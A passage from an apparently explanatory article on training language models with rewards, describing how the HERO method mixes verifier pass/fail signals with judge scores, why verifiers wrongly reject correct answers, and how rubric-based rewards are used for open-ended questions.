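Before this training, the model scored 48.2% and 47.1%. HERO scored highest in every row. It also had the best averages on a second, weaker model, leading by between 2 and 6 points.

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes, perhaps partly because some of the failures were correct. When Tao and colleagues tested verifiers on answers that are hard to check, the best one never passed a wrong answer, but it rejected 32% of the right ones. Another rejected 90%. Verifiers reject right answers for reasons such as an unexpected format. A judge that ranks these answers above the real failures is correcting some of the verifier's mistakes rather than giving partial credit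 for wrong answers. Those mistakes can't fully explain the benefit, though, because HERO's largest gain came from training on problems where the verifier should rarely be wrong.

HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the judge's scores vary widely. This raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy-to-check tests, and from 69.4% to 73.2% on one of the harder sets. The reason for the gain is unclear, because the weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, and ordinary GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation. Either HERO's version of GRPO skips that step or the gain is largely chance. Using a judge about ten times larger made little difference, with accuracies of 62.8% and 71.4% on the same tests.

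HERO keeps its partial credit throughout training, unlike the two-stage schedule that Li and colleagues tried, but it needs a verifier to separate passes from failures. For a medical answer, a program could check the dose, but a judge would have to decide whether the explanation was clear. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that instead chose the reward by question type, with a verifier for problems that had a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. This combination worked better than either reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer, such as the one about Tyrion's masks.
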